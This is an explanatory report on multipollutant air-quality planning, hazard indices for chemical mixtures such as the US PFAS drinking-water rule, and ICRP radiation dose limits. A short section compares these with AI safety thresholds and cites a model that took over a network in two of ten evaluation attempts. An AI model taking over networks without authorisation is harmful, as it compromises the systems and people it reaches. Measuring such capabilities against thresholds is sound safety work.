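Many air pollutants come from the same sources. A diesel engine emits particles, nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide, and one measure can reduce several of them. In *A multi–pollutant, risk–based approach to air quality management*, Wesson, Fann and colleagues (2010) assumed that retrofitting heavy diesel engines would cut their particles by about 14%, carbon monoxide by 17% and volatile organic compounds (vapours that help to form ozone) by 6%. A planner who needs to cut only particles may overlook the other benefits and choose a cheaper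 measure that reduces particles alone.

Controls on one pollutant can also raise another. Nitrogen oxides help form ozone, but the nitric oxide in fresh exhaust destroys some of it. In a city centre with heavy traffic, cutting nitrogen oxides can therefore raise ozone levels, at least for a time. Wesson and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that cutting volatile organic compounds would lower ozone in central Detroit more than cutting nitrogen oxides would.

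In 2004 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended that the EPA move from managing pollutants one by one to a risk-based multipollutant approach. Francesca Dominici and colleagues made a similar case to epidemiologists in 2010. But in the passage that Johns and colleagues quote, the Council said the science was not ready for multipollutant standards and suggested reviewing the standards for related pollutants at the same time. It did not ask for a single limit on the mixture. A city can plan how to meet several limits together without anyone setting a combined limit.

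The EPA's slide deck *Detroit Multipollutant* (2008) gives the economic argument for joint planning, which is that a city that meets each standard in turn at the lowest cost may not get the greatest health benefit for its money.

### The Detroit study

Wesson and colleagues, who worked at the EPA, tested this with computer models of Detroit's air in 2020, projected from 2002 emissions. They compared two plans. The first followed the usual practice of choosing one set of low-cost measures for particles and another for ozone. For the second, they looked for measures that would do at least as well at the monitors while reducing several pollutants at once, preferably near where many people live. This plan relied more on diesel retrofits, vehicle inspections and controls at metalworks.

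| Result in 2020 | Separate plans | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|
| Annual cost | $56 million | $66 million |
| Cut in fine particles | 1,747 tons | 3,183 tons |
| Cut in volatile organic compounds | 5,814 tons | 8,623 tons |
| Cut in sulphur dioxide | 10,297 tons | 2,429 tons |
| Fine particles at the Dearborn monitor (18.6 µg/m³ with neither plan) | 15.6 µg/m³ | 13.3 µg/m³ |
| Early deaths from particles avoided (two estimates) | 59 or 150 | 130 or 320 |
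| Value of health benefits | $1.1 billion | $2.4 billion |

For an extra $10 million a year, the joint plan produced about $1.3 billion more in benefits. Only the joint plan brought the Dearborn monitor within the separate annual particle limit, which was then 15 µg/m³.

But little of this gain came from combining pollutants. Ozone accounted for only about $2 million of the joint plan's $2.4 billion in benefits, and nearly all the rest came from fine particles. The joint plan cut 82% more tons of particles than the separate plans and made the cuts in better places, so the average local resident's exposure fell 2.7 times as much. A city could have made larger and better-placed cuts under the particle standard alone. The joint plan also cut much less sulphur dioxide. The study counted the particles that sulphur dioxide forms but left out the gas's direct effects on health. Wesson and colleagues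 acknowledge that including those effects might have changed the comparison.

The plans hardly differed in cancer risk. Wesson and colleagues had chosen cuts in volatile organic compounds mainly to reduce ozone, and they think that targeting benzene and cadmium would have lowered cancer risk more. For other illnesses they used a hazard index, which divides each exposure by its safe level and adds up the results. The highest index was 3 under the separate plans and 2 under the joint plan, which also left about 70% fewer people with an index above 1.

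Fann, Roman and colleagues (2011) also found that the joint approach roughly doubled the health benefits, but they analysed Detroit too, so this is not independent confirmation. Both plans aimed to meet the existing limits on particles and ozone. The study therefore supports choosing controls jointly and by their effect on health, but it gives no reason to drop the separate limits.

### Two daily indices for the same air

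Governments also combine pollutants in the daily indices that tell people whether the air is safe for exercise. The US Air Quality Index converts each pollutant's reading into a score from 0 to 500 and reports only the highest. The scale has bands, and within each band the score rises in a straight line:

score = I<sub>low</sub> + (C − C<sub>low</sub>) × (I<sub>high</sub> − I<sub>low</sub>) ÷ (C<sub>high</sub> − C<sub>low</sub>)

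C is the reading, C<sub>low</sub> and C<sub>high</sub> are the concentrations at the ends of its band, and I<sub>low</sub> and I<sub>high</sub> are the scores at those ends.

Canada's Air Quality Health Index adds the estimated effects of three pollutants:

index = (1,000 ÷ 10.4) × [(e<sup>0.000537 × ozone</sup> − 1) + (e<sup>0.000871 × nitrogen dioxide</sup> − 1) + (e<sup>0.000487 × fine particles</sup> − 1)]

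The gases are measured in parts per billion and the particles in µg/m³. Each term in round brackets is the estimated proportional rise in daily deaths from one pollutant. The factor at the front puts the total on a scale from 1 to 10, with "10+" for anything higher.

Suppose that on a smoggy day fine particles stay at 30 µg/m³, ozone at 60 parts per billion and nitrogen dioxide at 40 parts per billion, so that the indices' different averaging periods do not matter. On the American scale, particle levels from 9.1 to 35.4 µg/m³ correspond to scores from 51 to 100, so 30 µg/m³ scores 51 + 20.9 × 49 ÷ 26.3, or about 90. Ozone scores 67 and nitrogen dioxide 38. The index is the highest score, 90, which is rated "moderate". On the Canadian scale, ozone contributes 3.15, nitrogen dioxide 3.41 and particles 1.42. The total rounds to 8, which is rated "high" risk.

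| Day | Fine particles | Ozone | Nitrogen dioxide | US index | Canadian index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smog | 30 | 60 | 40 | 90 (moderate) | 8 (high) |
| Same particles, cleaner otherwise | 30 | 20 | 5 | 90 (moderate) | 3 (low) |
| Wildfire smoke | 150 | 20 | 5 | 225 (very unhealthy) | 9 (high) |

The American index uses only the worst pollutant's score. It is therefore the same on the first two days, even though the first has three times as much ozone and eight times as much nitrogen dioxide as the second. The two indices also rank the pollutants differently. On the smoggy day, nitrogen dioxide has the lowest American score but contributes the most to the Canadian total.

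The Canadian index responds too weakly to wildfire smoke. With five times as many particles as on the second day, it rises only to 9, still below the "very high" category, because particles have a small weight and the other two pollutants are low. British Columbia therefore uses a variant that adds the three pollutants on ordinary days but switches to a score for particles alone when that is higher, so that low readings for the other two pollutants can't mask a very high particle reading.

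### Why separate standards remain

Adding the effects of different pollutants works only if researchers can tell those effects apart, and pollutants from the same traffic tend to rise and fall together. Suppose hospital visits are 6% higher on days when particles and nitrogen dioxide are both high. Researchers who include only one of the two pollutants in their study will attribute the full 6% to it. Adding the results of two such studies, one for each pollutant, gives 12%, twice the true effect.

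Including both pollutants in one study helps, but it takes much more data. If their levels have a correlation of 0.9, measuring each effect with the same precision takes about 5.3 times as many observations, or 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9²), as it would if the levels were unrelated. *Pediatric emergency department visits and ambient Air pollution*, which covered Georgia from 2002 to 2008, found signs that single-pollutant estimates may be biased. But the estimates for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and sulphur dioxide changed only slightly when analysed together, possibly because those gases were only weakly correlated.

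The health effects of several pollutants may not add up. *Identification of Health Effects of Complex Air Pollution in China* found that several pollutants at once raised the risk of death by less than the sum of their separate effects. But *A tensor product quasi-Poisson model for estimating health effects* cites many studies in which combinations did more harm than that sum. A regulator who wanted one limit for the mixture would have to choose between these findings. The EPA (2008) called the multipollutant approach a challenge because it requires a better understanding of how pollutants interact.

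The wording of the Clean Air Act is another obstacle. It lets the EPA's scientific assessments cover interactions between pollutants, but it calls for standards for each listed pollutant. The EPA came closest to a joint standard with nitrogen and sulphur oxides, which both make lakes more acidic. Johns and colleagues report that it considered a secondary standard for their combined effect. In 2012 it decided that the science was too uncertain to set one, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2014. When the EPA returned to the problem in 2024, it reviewed the pollutants together but tightened only the limit on sulphur dioxide.

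Litigation makes it harder for the EPA to try new kinds of limit. The EPA announced in June 2021 that it would reconsider the particle standard, and it has until February 2027 to identify the areas that don't meet the new one. Changing one number in a familiar kind of standard has taken more than five years to reach that stage. A limit on a mixture of pollutants would also be harder to defend in court. Judges defer to the EPA's scientific judgement, but since a Supreme Court ruling in 2024 they decide for themselves whether a law gives an agency the power it claims.

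### Air standards and AI thresholds

AI developers also set limits one category at a time and could borrow the four-part structure. A threshold that specifies a test still needs a form. For example, GPT-5.5, which took over a network in two of ten attempts, would cross a threshold of one success in ten attempts but not one of a 50% success rate. The Detroit study suggests that developers could also keep separate triggers while choosing safeguards for their combined effect.

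The comparison fails on measurement. The Dearborn monitor measures the air people breathe, and the weights in the Canadian index come from records of deaths. Nobody can measure AI risk directly, and there are no records of AI-enabled epidemics from which to derive similar weights.

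## Adding up chemicals that each meet their own limit

Several chemicals can harm a person together even when each is below its own safe level. Separate limits cannot prevent this, because each limit covers only one chemical. The EPA sets its outdoor air standards one pollutant at a time, but in 2024 it adopted a combined limit for four chemicals in drinking water.

### Eight chemicals with no visible effect alone

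Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "Nothing"*, tested eight substances that weakly imitate the hormone oestrogen, including bisphenol A, used in plastics, and genistein, found in soya. They used yeast genetically modified to respond to oestrogen-like chemicals. They mixed the eight substances in proportion to their potency, so that none could dominate, and kept each well below the concentration at which it had a detectable effect alone. The mixture still produced a substantial response.

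An effect too small to detect may still be above zero. Suppose each chemical produces a share d² ÷ (1 + d²) of the maximum response, where d is its dose divided by the dose that produces half the maximum. At d = 0.1, the response is about 1% of the maximum, which many experiments would miss. The table shows three ways to predict the combined effect of eight such doses.

| Method | Calculation | Predicted response |
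|---|---|---|
| Effect summation | 8 × 1% | 8% |
| Independent action (each chemical works separately) | 1 − 0.99<sup>8</sup> | 7.7% |
| Dose addition (the chemicals work like one chemical) | d = 0.8, so 0.64 ÷ 1.64 | 39% |

Dose addition predicts a far larger effect than the other two methods because the response rises steeply with dose, so eight times the dose has about 39 times the effect. In the yeast experiment, the dose addition prediction closely matched the measured response, while the other two predictions were clearly too low.

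Later work found the same pattern in animals, which matters because a response in yeast is not an illness. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* describes an effect of more than 50% in live fish exposed to a mixture of chemicals, each at a concentration that had no effect alone. Kortenkamp concluded in *Ten Years of Mixing Cocktails* that dose addition can predict the combined effects of hormone disruptors of the same type, such as those that imitate oestrogen or those that block male hormones.

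### The hazard quotient and the hazard index

To apply dose addition, a regulator needs a reference level for each chemical, which is an exposure it considers safe. A chemical's hazard quotient is a person's exposure to it divided by that level. The hazard index, which the Detroit air study also used, is the sum of the quotients.

Suppose someone takes in 6 units of a chemical with a reference level of 10, 10 units of another with a level of 20, and 2 units of a third with a level of 5. The quotients are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Each is below 1, so every chemical meets its own limit, but they add up to an index of 1.5, so the mixture fails. If only the highest quotient counted, as only the highest pollutant score does in the US Air Quality Index, the result would be 0.6 and the mixture would pass.

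The regulator could bring this index down to 1 by cutting all three exposures by a third, or by removing only the chemical at 0.5. Both options are equally good under the index, so a fall in exposure to one chemical can offset a rise in exposure to another.

### Which chemicals to add

Dose addition makes sense for chemicals that act alike, because one behaves like a weaker or stronger version of another. Independent action suits chemicals that cause harm in unrelated ways. Under independent action, doses that are each harmless remain harmless together, so separate limits are enough. But if each limit allows a small risk, the risks add up, as they do across an AI model's harm categories.

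The EPA's drinking-water rule covers PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals found in products such as stain repellents and firefighting foams. When the EPA wrote the rule, there was disagreement about how similar chemicals had to be for their risks to be added together. Some critics wanted evidence that the four chemicals in the index cause the same changes inside cells. The EPA's *PFAS National Primary Drinking Water Regulation* (2024) relies instead on their similar health effects, such as harm to the liver and thyroid. The agency's Science Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, supported this approach, reasoning that different changes in cells can contribute to the same illness. Data on those changes are also missing for many PFAS.

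Regulators can also calculate a separate index for each organ. In the example, suppose the liver is the most sensitive organ for the first two chemicals and the thyroid is for the last one, which damages the liver only at four times the dose. The last chemical then adds 0.1 to the liver index, bringing it to 1.2. If the other two don't affect the thyroid, the thyroid index is 0.4. The general index of 1.5 overstates the problem for both organs.

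The EPA still chose the general index, because no organ-specific reference levels existed for its four PFAS and an organ index would understate the danger if it left out a chemical for lack of data. That caution is reasonable, but it means some mixtures will fail even though no organ is over its limit. Critics called the general index a screening tool, unsuitable for a legal standard. The EPA replied that its advisers had not confined it to screening, and that it had long used the index when deciding how to clean up contaminated land. The objection still has some merit, because failing a legal limit can force a town to buy a treatment plant rather than just prompt a closer look.

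### What an index above 1 means

An index above 1 means that the combined exposure is higher than the regulator considers safe. It does not give the probability of illness, and an index of 2 does not mean twice the risk of an index of 1. An index below 1 is reassuring only about the chemicals included in the sum.

Reference levels also have different safety margins. Toxicologists often take a dose that did no harm in animals and divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others, and by more if studies are missing. Suppose two chemicals each have a harmless dose of 3,000 units in rats. One has good data, so toxicologists divide by 100 and get a reference level of 30. The other has poor data, so they divide by 3,000 and get a reference level of 1.

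Someone exposed to 22.5 units of the well-studied chemical and 0.75 units of the other has two quotients of 0.75 and an index of 1.5. But the first exposure is 1/133 of the harmless dose in rats, and the second is 1/4,000 of it. If new studies justified dividing by 100 for both chemicals, the second quotient would drop to 0.025 and the index to about 0.8, even though the exposures had not changed. The index therefore reflects uncertainty about the chemicals as well as their danger. A regulator may want that, but should check how far each exposure is below the harmless dose before treating the larger quotient as the larger threat.

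The EPA considers such reference doses precise to a factor of ten at best, so it rounds the index to one significant figure. The 1.5 in the worked example therefore rounds to 2 and fails, although 1.49 would have rounded to 1 and passed.

### When chemicals strengthen each other

Chemicals can also do more harm together than dose addition predicts (synergy), or less (antagonism). The ordinary index doesn't account for either. The EPA's policy is to assume dose addition for chemicals with similar effects unless data show otherwise.

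In 1996 researchers made the most dramatic claim of synergy among hormone disruptors, that pairs of weakly oestrogenic pesticides were enormously more potent together, but they withdrew it after problems in reproducing the result. Evans, Scholze and Kortenkamp (2012), in *Additive Mixture Effects of Estrogenic Chemicals in Human Cell-Based Assays*, describe a growing body of experiments whose results addition predicts well, with small deviations in some studies. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency published an animal study of the pesticides vinclozolin and procymidone that detected no departure from addition. Synergy does occur, however. *Systemically Achievable Doses of Beer Flavonoids Induce Estrogenicity in Human Endometrial Cells* reports it between plant compounds from beer and certain pesticides.

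It is harder to say how common synergy is at low doses. In 2011 Alan Boobis and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that reported synergy in mammals or their cells. Only six gave useful estimates of its size at low doses, and in those it exceeded the additive prediction by no more than a factor of four. Because they selected studies that reported synergy, their review could not show how often it happens. A 2014 review by Nina Cedergreen comes closer to showing this. She counted a pair of chemicals as synergistic if the mixture needed less than half the predicted concentration to have its effect. By that definition, 7% of pesticide pairs, 3% of metal pairs and 26% of pairs of chemicals that keep ships' hulls clean were synergistic. But most of these tests were on wildlife, often at higher concentrations than occur outdoors.

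If a mixture were four times as toxic as addition predicts, an index of 0.4 would be as worrying as an ordinary index of 1.6. Regulators can adjust the quotients for known interactions, but four chemicals have 6 pairs to study and twenty have 190. Addition is a reasonable default for similar chemicals, and its errors seem smaller than the uncertainty in many reference levels.

### The American limit on four PFAS

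The EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances Hazard Index* (2024) gives the formula for drinking water, with concentrations in parts per trillion:

index = PFHxS ÷ 10 + PFNA ÷ 10 + GenX ÷ 10 + PFBS ÷ 2,000

The limit of 1 applies to the average of the last four quarterly results, and only when at least two of the chemicals are present at levels a laboratory can reliably measure. PFHxS, PFNA and GenX also each have their own limit of 10 parts per trillion.

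The EPA's *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* (2024), a guide to rounding, includes an example in which water meets every individual limit but breaks the combined limit. In two of the four quarters, the water has 6 parts per trillion of PFHxS, 5 of GenX, 4 of PFNA and 5 of PFBS, which add 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.0025 to the index. No chemical averages more than 6.5 parts per trillion over the year, but the index averages 1.55, which rounds to 2. In another example, the index averages 1.45, which rounds to 1, so the water passes.

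The rule excludes some of the small contributions that the index is meant to catch, because a utility calculating the index for compliance must count any reading below the reliably measurable level as zero. Suppose water contains 8 parts per trillion of PFHxS, 4.9 of GenX and 3.9 of PFNA. The quotients add up to 1.68, which would round to 2 and fail. But the GenX and PFNA readings are just below the reliably measurable levels of 5 and 4, so they count as zero and the utility records an index of 0.8, which passes. The convention avoids penalising utilities for unreliable readings.

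PFBS has no individual limit. Water with 10,000 parts per trillion of PFBS and nothing else would have an index of 5 without breaking the rule, because the index limit applies only to mixtures.

The EPA's 2023 proposal had only the index, which would also have applied to a single chemical. The final version added the individual limits, partly because utilities and the public find them easier to understand. Two better-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, are outside the index and have their own limits of 4 parts per trillion. The EPA considers both likely to cause cancer and knows of no safe dose, so its health goal for each is zero, and calculating a quotient for either would mean dividing by zero.

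State data in the rule suggest that the index adds few extra cases, because most water systems that exceeded it would probably have exceeded an individual limit too. Systems with an index above 1 served about 4.7 million people, and systems with PFHxS above its limit of 10 parts per trillion served about 4.3 million.

### The move to withdraw it

In May 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, announced that it would rescind the index and the three individual limits of 10. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the agency asked the D.C. Circuit that September to strike them down. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without full argument, and in March it refused to put that part of the case on hold.

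The EPA then proposed to withdraw the limits itself, on procedural grounds, in *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026), announced on 18 May. The Safe Drinking Water Act allows the agency to propose a limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate" a chemical. In 2023 the EPA took this to include a preliminary determination and published both together. It now reads the phrase to mean only the final determination, so the public must have a chance to comment on whether to regulate a chemical before the EPA proposes a limit. NRDC (2026), an environmental group, calls this reading wrong. Opponents can also argue that withdrawing the limits would violate the Act's requirement that revised standards maintain or increase the protection of health.

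The EPA's *Proposed PFAS Rescission Rule* states that the proposal is based only on procedure and that later limits could be stricter, so none of this is evidence against adding the doses.

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 18 September 2026. The EPA had not finalized its proposal by 21 November, according to Jones (2026) in *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*, so the index was still law. Utilities don't have to comply with it until April 2029, so there is no record yet of how well it works.

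### Tightening every limit instead

The European Union has debated a different remedy, the mixture assessment factor, which divides every chemical's reference level by the same number to allow for exposure to other chemicals. With a factor of 5, exposure to each chemical would have to stay at or below a fifth of its usual reference level. In 2020 the European Commission committed to assessing how to introduce such a factor into REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, but its plans to revise that law have been delayed repeatedly.

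| Quotients | Hazard index | Factor of 5 (each quotient at most 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 | 1.5, fails | All three fail |
| One chemical at 0.3 | 0.3, passes | Fails |
| Ten chemicals at 0.15 each | 1.5, fails | All ten pass |

A factor of 5 guarantees an index of 1 or less only if people encounter no more than five chemicals at their tightened limits. It can also restrict a chemical that people encounter alone. Chemical companies have similarly objected to a general factor, arguing that a few substances cause most of the risk in real mixtures.

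With the factor, a company needs to know only about its own product, which is a large practical advantage. A water utility can measure four chemicals at the same tap, but a paint manufacturer cannot know which cleaning products its customers also use. An index therefore suits a regulator that can measure the whole mixture, while a factor suits one that has to approve products separately. The size of the factor should depend on how many other exposures are likely.

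### Conditions for adding ratios

Anyone can divide measurements by their limits and add the results, whether the measurements are of chemicals in water or of an AI model's abilities. The total is informative only if several conditions hold:

- The measurements are on a scale where half the limit means half as much of whatever does the harm. Water with 5 parts per trillion of a chemical contains half as much as water with 10, but a test score of 30 need not represent half the danger of a score of 60.
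- The limits sit at comparable distances from harm. Otherwise equal ratios can represent very different dangers, as they did for the two chemicals with the same harmless dose in rats.
- The exposures contribute to the same harm. If one damages the liver and another only the thyroid, adding them requires a separate judgement about how much each injury matters.
- The same people face the exposures over the same period. If one town's water has a quotient of 0.6 and another's has 0.9, nobody has an index of 1.5.
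- The exposures do not strongly strengthen or weaken each other, or somebody has measured the interaction and corrected for it.

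## Limiting total radiation dose and organ doses together

Radiation protection limits both the total dose and the doses to particular organs. Doses to the lungs and stomach both raise a person's chance of cancer, so regulators can add them and cap the sum. Skin burns and cataracts are a different kind of harm, and the doses that cause them may hardly change the sum, so the skin and eyes have their own limits.

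Most of the numbers come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity founded in 1928. It has no legal power, but almost all national radiation rules draw on its advice. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103, date from 2007.

### From energy to effective dose

Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in a tissue, divided by the tissue's mass. Its unit is the gray (Gy), which is one joule per kilogram.

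Equivalent dose allows for the fact that some kinds of radiation cause more cancer than others for the same energy. For a tissue T, it is the absorbed dose D from each type of radiation R, multiplied by a radiation weight and added up:

H<sub>T</sub> = Σ<sub>R</sub> w<sub>R</sub> × D<sub>T,R</sub>

The radiation weight is 1 for X-rays, gamma rays and electrons, 2 for protons and 20 for alpha particles. For neutrons it ranges from about 2.5 to 21, depending on their energy. The unit of equivalent dose is the sievert (Sv), and most limits are given in thousandths of a sievert (mSv).

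Effective dose combines the tissues. It is the sum of their equivalent doses, each multiplied by a tissue weight:

E = Σ<sub>T</sub> w<sub>T</sub> × H<sub>T</sub>

| Tissues | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| Red bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach, breast | 0.12 |
| Average of 14 other tissues, including the heart, kidneys and prostate | 0.12 |
| Gonads | 0.08 |
| Bladder, oesophagus, liver, thyroid | 0.04 |
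| Bone surface, brain, salivary glands, skin | 0.01 |

Suppose a worker inhales dust whose alpha particles deliver 1 mGy to the lungs. The equivalent dose to the lungs is 20 mSv, which adds 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 mSv to the effective dose. If gamma rays also give the whole body 3 mSv, all of it is added because the tissue weights sum to 1, and the worker's effective dose is 5.4 mSv.

### How ICRP derived the weights

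ICRP first estimated how many extra cancers of each type a given dose causes over a lifetime, using data from survivors of the atomic bombs in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whom researchers had followed for decades. Most survivors received their dose all at once, and animal experiments suggest that small or gradual doses do less harm per unit of dose, so ICRP halved the estimates for every cancer except leukaemia.

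ICRP then had to apply the Japanese results to other countries. Stomach cancer, for example, is 12 times as common in Japan as in the United States. If radiation adds a fixed number of cases, a given dose causes as many extra stomach cancers in Americans as in Japanese people. If radiation multiplies the existing rate, the same dose causes a twelfth as many in Americans. ICRP could not tell from the data which was right, so it gave the two answers equal weight for the stomach and most other organs.

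The last steps turn numbers of cancers into "detriment", which also reflects how often each cancer kills, how much survivors suffer and how many years of life people lose.

| Step | Lung | Thyroid | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cancers per 10,000 people per sievert | 114 | 33 | 1,000 |
| Share that are fatal | 89% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Cases after weighting for death and suffering | 113 | 9.8 | 4 |
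| Years lost, relative to the average cancer | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| Detriment | 90 | 12.7 | 4 |
| Share of the total detriment | 15.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Final tissue weight | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

Radiation causes almost nine times as many skin cancers as lung cancers, but the skin cancers contribute less than a twentieth as much detriment. ICRP rounded the results to four weights and adjusted some by judgement. For instance, it raised the thyroid's weight to 0.04 because children are especially prone to thyroid cancer after exposure.

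### Why there are two kinds of limit

ICRP recommends that a worker's effective dose average no more than 20 mSv a year over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv. The limit for the public is 1 mSv a year. These limits cap the chance of cancer and of harm to later generations. ICRP assumes this chance rises with every additional dose. For adults it puts the detriment at 4.2% per sievert, so a year at 20 mSv adds a risk of about 1 in 1,200.

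Tissue damage such as a burn appears only when radiation has killed many cells in one place, so it does not happen below a certain dose. Effective dose is a poor guide to this damage because it averages the dose over the whole skin and then multiplies it by 0.01, the skin's tissue weight. An X-ray dose of 10,000 mSv to one hundredth of the skin is enough to cause a burn, but it adds only 1 mSv to the effective dose. The lens of the eye has no tissue weight, so a dose to the lens alone adds nothing.

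The 2007 recommendations therefore also limit a worker's equivalent dose to 500 mSv a year for the skin, 500 mSv for the hands and feet, and 150 mSv for the lens of the eye. The skin limit applies to every square centimetre, however small the exposed area.

Most organs do not need a separate limit, because the limit on total dose protects them. If a worker's entire 20 mSv came from a dose to the bone marrow, the marrow would receive 20 ÷ 0.12, or about 167 mSv a year. Blood cell production falls only above about 400 mSv a year.

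### Exposures that pass one limit and fail another

The table applies the limits to three workers who receive the same dose every year for five years.

| Annual dose | Effective dose (limit 20 mSv) | Skin (limit 500 mSv) | Lens (2007 limit 150 mSv) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 mSv to all the skin and nowhere else | 6, passes | 600, fails | 0, passes |
| 25 mSv to the whole body | 25, fails | 25, passes | 25, passes |
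| 100 mSv to the lens and nowhere else | 0, passes | 0, passes | 100, passes |

The first worker's effective dose is 0.01 × 600 = 6 mSv, less than a third of the total limit, but the skin dose exceeds the skin limit. If only a tenth of the skin received 600 mSv, the effective dose would fall to 0.6 mSv, and the skin dose would still exceed its limit.

The second worker's organs are each far below their own limits, but the small doses together make the risk of cancer too high. One year at 25 mSv would be acceptable if doses in other years were lower, but five such years total 125 mSv, above the 100 mSv allowed by the five-year average limit.

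The third worker met every limit in 2007, but would fail today.

### The 2011 cut in the eye-lens limit

The lens limit of 150 mSv a year dated from 1980. According to Kosako, Yoshida and Hamada (2013), it rested on the belief that cataracts serious enough to impair vision required a total dose above 8 Sv. Fifty years at the limit comes to 7.5 Sv, just below that level.

By 2007 ICRP knew of cataracts at lower doses than expected, among bomb survivors and people treated with radiation for birthmarks as children. It kept the limit but set up a group to review it. In April 2011 it lowered the threshold to 0.5 Gy and the limit to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no year above 50 mSv.

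Stewart, Akleyev and colleagues (2012) explain in *ICRP Statement on Tissue Reactions / Early and Late Effects of Radiation* why earlier estimates of the cataract threshold were ten times higher. Cataracts take longer to appear after smaller doses, and many of the older studies stopped too soon. They also included few people with low doses and used methods that missed early changes in the lens.

The new threshold of 0.5 Gy is also uncertain. It is the dose at which about 1% of people develop a cataract, but its confidence interval includes zero, so there may be no safe dose. For exposure spread over many years, most of the evidence is about minor clouding that does not impair vision. If the threshold applies to a career's total dose, as Stewart and colleagues assume, a worker exposed at the new limit would reach it after 25 years.

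The limit on effective dose did not change, because the new evidence concerned cataracts rather than cancer. The IAEA (2013), the UN's nuclear agency, had adopted the new lens limit in its safety standards by September 2011. National law can take longer. Japan amended its regulations in 2021, according to a later update by its Ministry of the Environment (2013). IRPA (2013), the international association of radiation protection professionals, reported some concern about how to apply the new limit in practice.

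Revising a tissue weight has wider effects than revising one organ's limit. In 2007 ICRP cut the weight for the gonads from 0.20 to 0.08, mainly because it had lowered its estimate of inherited harm, and raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 to 0.12. A dose of 200 mSv to the gonads alone used to count as 40 mSv, which was above the total limit, and now counts as 16 mSv, which is below it. ICRP warned that the lower weight did not justify higher doses to the gonads where people could control them.

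### Averages over age and sex

Two people with the same effective dose can face different risks. ICRP's estimate of 112 extra breast cancers per 10,000 people per sievert is an average for men and women. Since men rarely get breast cancer, the figure for women alone must be about twice as high. Risk also depends on age, as the estimate for thyroid cancer is 33 cases in a population of all ages but only 9 among adults of working age.

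ICRP acknowledges these differences and publishes separate estimates for each sex, but as a matter of policy it keeps one set of weights so that the system is simple and applies to everyone. It defines effective dose for an imaginary "Reference Person" and advises against using it to judge an individual's risk. Someone who wants to know whether radiation caused a particular woman's breast cancer should start from the dose to her breasts and risk estimates for women of her age.

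This is a good reply to the criticism that effective dose misstates individual risk, since ICRP does not intend it to measure that. The reply is a weaker defence of the limit itself, which lets some workers face more risk than others.

### Value judgements in a physical unit

The gray and the sievert are both joules per kilogram, but only the gray is a purely physical measure. The number of sieverts also depends on how bad the ICRP considers each disease.

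Its treatment of skin cancer shows how much this can matter. For most cancers, ICRP counts a non-fatal case as at least a tenth as bad as a fatal one. It made an exception for skin cancer because the type radiation causes usually involves little pain or lasting harm from treatment. Without that exception, the skin's detriment would be about 104 instead of 4, higher than the lung's. If the skin had then received the same weight as the lung, the first worker's effective dose would have been 72 mSv instead of 6, above the total limit.

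ICRP is open about the subjective element. It kept its adjusted weights within about a factor of two of the calculated shares. When it repeated the calculation with several other risk models, the total detriment changed by less than a factor of two. These checks test the cancer estimates but cannot show whether ICRP's view of skin cancer is right.

The sievert is also confusing because it is the unit for both equivalent and effective dose. The first worker, for example, has a skin dose of 600 mSv and an effective dose of 6 mSv from the same exposure. The radiation weights also reflect cancer risk, so they do not suit limits meant to prevent burns and cataracts. A neutron dose of 30 mGy with a weight of 20 counts as 600 mSv and exceeds the skin limit, although neutrons' extra power to damage tissue is two to five times smaller than their extra power to cause cancer.

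In 2021 ICRP concluded that organ limits should switch to absorbed dose. The current limits can stay in place until it issues new general recommendations, which it is now preparing. It has not yet decided how to weight different kinds of radiation for tissue damage.

### Whether small doses do any harm

Adding doses depends on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that each additional millisievert adds the same risk of cancer, however small the total dose. If doses below 10 mSv a year did no harm, a job that gave someone 8 mSv would be harmless with no other exposure, but could be harmful if they already received 8 mSv elsewhere. Regulators could not then work out the added risk from the added dose alone.

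Among the bomb survivors, the increase in cancer was proportional to dose down to about 100 mGy. Below that, any effect is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in cancer rates. The results of a study of about 400,000 nuclear workers in 15 countries fit the linear model, but they also fit risks higher or lower than it predicts. Only 6% of the workers had died by the end of the study, and smoking seemed to explain part of the increase in cancer.

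In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued for a practical threshold. Other critics think that small doses are more dangerous than the linear model predicts. ICRP considers the evidence for that view weak, and accepts that a threshold is possible. It calls the linear model plausible and prudent, but doubts that anyone will ever clearly prove it. It therefore advises against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations to predict cancer deaths.

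### The American rule changes

The dispute became political in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the linear model. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order described the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis". Trump also ordered the Commission to reconsider the rule that doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which requires companies to reduce doses even below the limits when they can do so at reasonable cost. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order also directed the Commission to consider "determinate radiation limits".

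The Department of Energy has since removed ALARA from its regulations. In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to do the same while keeping its dose limits for workers and the public. The proposal retains the linear model but narrows where it applies, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026). It would also raise the limits on doses from radioactive material that plants discharge, as the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* reports. The NRC planned to issue the final rules in November.

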